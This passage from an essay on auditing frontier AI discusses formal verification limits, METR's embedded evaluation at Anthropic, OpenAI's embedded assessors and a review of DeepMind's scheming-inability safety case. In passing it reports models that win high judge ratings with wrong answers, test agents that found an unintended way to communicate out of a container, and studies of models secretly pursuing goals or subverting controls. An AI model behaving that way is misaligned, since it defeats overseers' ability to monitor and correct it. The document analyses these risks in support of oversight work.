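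Experts can specify sorting correctly because they have had decades to think about it, but larger programs are much harder to specify. By its developers' count in 2009, the top-level specification of seL4 ran to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the code, so anyone who wants to know what the proof guarantees still has a lot to read. Many of the rules a program should follow are also never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

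An AI can draft the specification too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Anthropic's Boris Cherny had a Claude model describe one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the proof is about the model's own description of the code and of what the code should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed. Their reasoning is still sound, because an AI that misunderstands a requirement may write the misunderstanding into both the program and the specification, and the proof will then succeed.

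One way to check a specification is to test it against the system it describes. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran over 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results differed in 0.05% of cases, or roughly 850 programs, and all the differences were known oddities, according to OpenNET. The proof alone could not have revealed them, because it shows only that the interpreter matches the specification.

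In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) revisits a 1970s argument by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. They held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, discussing and using it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. A small proof-checking kernel largely answers this objection for proofs, but the objection still holds for long specifications, which are trustworthy only if people read and discuss them.

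### Why honesty has no specification

To prove that a model is honest, a developer might write a specification that requires every statement the model makes to be true. No computer can check that without a complete and correct description of the world. The specification also differs from what people mean by honesty, since an honest person can be mistaken and a dishonest one can mislead with true statements. A model that never answers would also meet it.

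A better definition of honesty might be that the model never says what it believes to be false. Proving this would require defining belief in terms of the model's weights and activations, which nobody knows how to do well enough. Good judgment is even harder to define, because whether a decision was wise depends on circumstances that the specification's author could not have listed.

A developer could choose a precise substitute, such as "a judge model rates every answer at least 7 out of 10". That is a mathematical statement about two networks, so in principle it can be proved or disproved. But a proof would only show that the answers get high ratings, and models can learn to give wrong answers that a judge model rates highly.

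Some safety requirements can be stated exactly, mostly those about the software around the model. For example, a developer can try to prove that an agent's container never opens a network connection, whatever the model inside attempts. This proof doesn't require a theory of the model. But it covers only the routes out that someone included in the description of the system, and OpenAI's test agents found a way to communicate, one their developers had not intended.

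### What has been proved about neural networks

Researchers can prove some things about a network's own behaviour. The simplest method follows ranges of numbers through the network instead of single inputs. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*a* − *b* and replaces negative results with zero. If *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. The next layer takes that range as its input, and so on to the end. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is then higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no input in the original range can change the answer.

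The ranges become too wide as they pass through more layers. If two neurons always give the same output, the difference between them is zero. But the method tracks only each neuron's range, so if both ranges run from 0 to 1, it allows any difference from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used an exact method on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons. They proved, for instance, that a network would never give certain wrong advice within a defined set of situations. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove only that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, not that the label is correct.

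The results for language models are far more modest. In 2024 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracy rates for 151 tiny models that pick the largest of a few numbers. One way to prove such a rate is to run the model on every possible input. Shorter proofs required the researchers to understand how the model worked, and they could prove only a lower accuracy where their understanding was incomplete. So proofs about trained networks may depend on the human understanding that people hope they will replace. Nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about a leading model.

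A newer kind of proof establishes which model is running rather than how it behaves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response. An outsider could use such a proof to confirm that customers are getting the model that auditors tested, not a cheaper or altered one.

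*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computation as the response itself. That is too much computation to prove every response, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample. Proving one response in 100 would add 70% to 95% to an AI company's computing bill, and proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1%. If the company could not predict which responses the auditor would choose, it could not substitute another model for many of them without risking detection.

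## How much of the shortfall comes from access, time and staff?

A proof of which model is running helps an outsider only if the company agrees to produce one. Most other things auditors need also depend on the company, which decides which records they see, how long they stay and what they may publish. When an audit fails for one of these reasons, people could fix it by deciding differently, but they can't come to understand a neural network just by deciding to.

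### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and figures on computing power. It called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

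METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Both figures are very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method.

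Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report seems to have changed what METR concluded. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had much less reason to suspect this.

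An earlier review also shows the value of giving a second reader access to private material. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk from automated research was very low, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate and agreed only because of evidence from elsewhere. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which someone who saw only the summary would probably have missed.

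The public can't check METR's latest conclusions in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could list the evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

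Redacting ways to speed up AI research is reasonable, since publishing them would help other developers and make a slowdown harder. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular one serves. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which has its own conflicts of interest. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any secrets.

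Redaction was one limit, and a dropped check was another. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so more staff or better tools would not have helped.

Even full access would not have settled everything. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

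### Evaluators with desks in the building

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and office space. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports. Under the terms Amodei proposed, it can redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

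On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may also explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

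The best reason for evaluators to work inside a company is that some problems arise long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. On-site evaluators can also check whether the company monitors all the agents it runs. Too little time also limits testing, as Apollo found when it had only three days to test Astra.

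OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

Critics also doubt that evaluators can stay independent while working in a company's offices. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks come to see employees as friends, which makes criticism difficult. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact in its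 first proposal has already failed on safety.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it isn't, because METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

These objections are good reasons not to treat an embedded evaluator as a regulator, but weaker reasons to prefer evaluators who stay outside, since METR's work at Anthropic produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. Companies can also reduce the risk of capture. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors between teams. These measures don't give evaluators expertise they lack. If Chiodo is right that an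 audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, six people can cover only a small part of a large AI company. They also face the problem he describes of having too many documents, unless employees have time to explain what matters.

### Reviewing a safety case from outside

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

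For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case, with six reviewers each working roughly one day a week for three months. Their only contact with DeepMind was some clarification of the main claim beforehand and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft.

The reviewers objected to the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm. They pointed to two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Although neither was sabotage, both show that a single change can do enormous damage without any stealth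 if it gets past ordinary controls.

The reviewers' second main criticism was that the safety case relied on human oversight without justification. The safety case compared the model to a supervised employee but did not say what the supervision involved in practice. Barrett and colleagues consider the comparison weak because AI systems work faster and at greater scale, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more than people can realistically review. The supervisors may also be tired, short of time or too trusting. DeepMind had identified some related weaknesses itself.

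DeepMind could have resolved several of the reviewers' doubts with a few conversations. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model, which teams would use it, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and they spent part of the review reconstructing this kind of information. But talking to DeepMind's staff or having another three months would not have changed their conclusion that tests of a model's behaviour can't, on their own, give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

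### Longer audits and oral examinations

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary of the scheme, auditors at AAL-2 and above have deep access for months at a time. They examine the company's governance, security and safety processes as well as its models, and can interview staff to learn how procedures work in practice. METR's assessment of Anthropic had some of these features, but it focused on one question, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

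None of these levels requires auditors to find out whether the developers understand their own work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test this understanding and make it a condition of release.

The auditors first learn the company's systems, as new technical staff would, and then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. They choose a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They have to hold the meeting soon after announcing the audit, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known.

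The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or write answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished. The auditors can use AI to prepare, but they have to run the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding.

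| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For each important aspect, at least one contributor understood it well enough | Work continues |
| Conditional pass | A gap in something that isn't critical | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A critical gap, or weak understanding of an important part | Releases that depend on the work stop until auditors verify a remedy |
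| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it does |

After repeated failures, a unit would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Contributors could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. A failure should not count against anyone in a performance review, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

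Seventeen audits would almost certainly expose a 25% failure rate. With four contributors and two auditors at each, the meetings would take about 150 hours of people's time in total. Preparation would take much longer, because the auditors need to know as much as the specialists they question. Few people know that much, and AI companies want to hire them too.

A harder problem is that many contributions might fail the audits at first. Reviewers of open-source AI projects already comment less on each change, and some laboratory staff say they barely read code. If many contributions did fail, a company would have to halt much of its work, so it would have a strong incentive to reject the audits or press for lenient grades. Even a team that passes and understands its design well can overlook a flaw.

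Competition makes a voluntary halt less likely. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because otherwise the halt would only change who leads. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to every developer, but a less convincing one against all voluntary checks, since a company can examine a sample of its work without stopping the rest.

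### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires a different kind of human understanding. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them.

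The requirement was due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The law requires less than a comprehension audit in two ways. It concerns the people who oversee a system in use, who do not need to know how it was built. It also does not clearly specify how much they must understand, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. A provider could supply clear instructions and a stop button without anyone testing whether the overseer would notice a mistake. Nuclear regulators go further and examine the operators themselves, but nuclear engineers understand the principles of a reactor far better than anyone understands those of a large model.

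### Slowing down so that checking can catch up

If companies can't expand auditing fast enough, they could slow the development of the systems that need auditing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, Krywko reports. Embedded evaluators would verify that companies kept to any such commitment.

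If AI advanced more slowly, every improvement in auditing would last longer. Doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by six months if the work quadruples each year, but by a year if the work doubles. Assessments would also go out of date more slowly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60% during an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic.

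Amodei announced first steps on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay. Auditors could still use all six weeks to study existing models, but METR needed about twice that long to answer one question.

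A single delay also leaves the later rate of growth unchanged, but some proposals would affect that rate. Bodkin and colleagues cite one by Lifland and colleagues that would cap the computing power companies use for capabilities research and make them wait before using a new model to develop AI. To confirm that a company was respecting the cap, an auditor would have to see how it divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped that check from METR's assessment.
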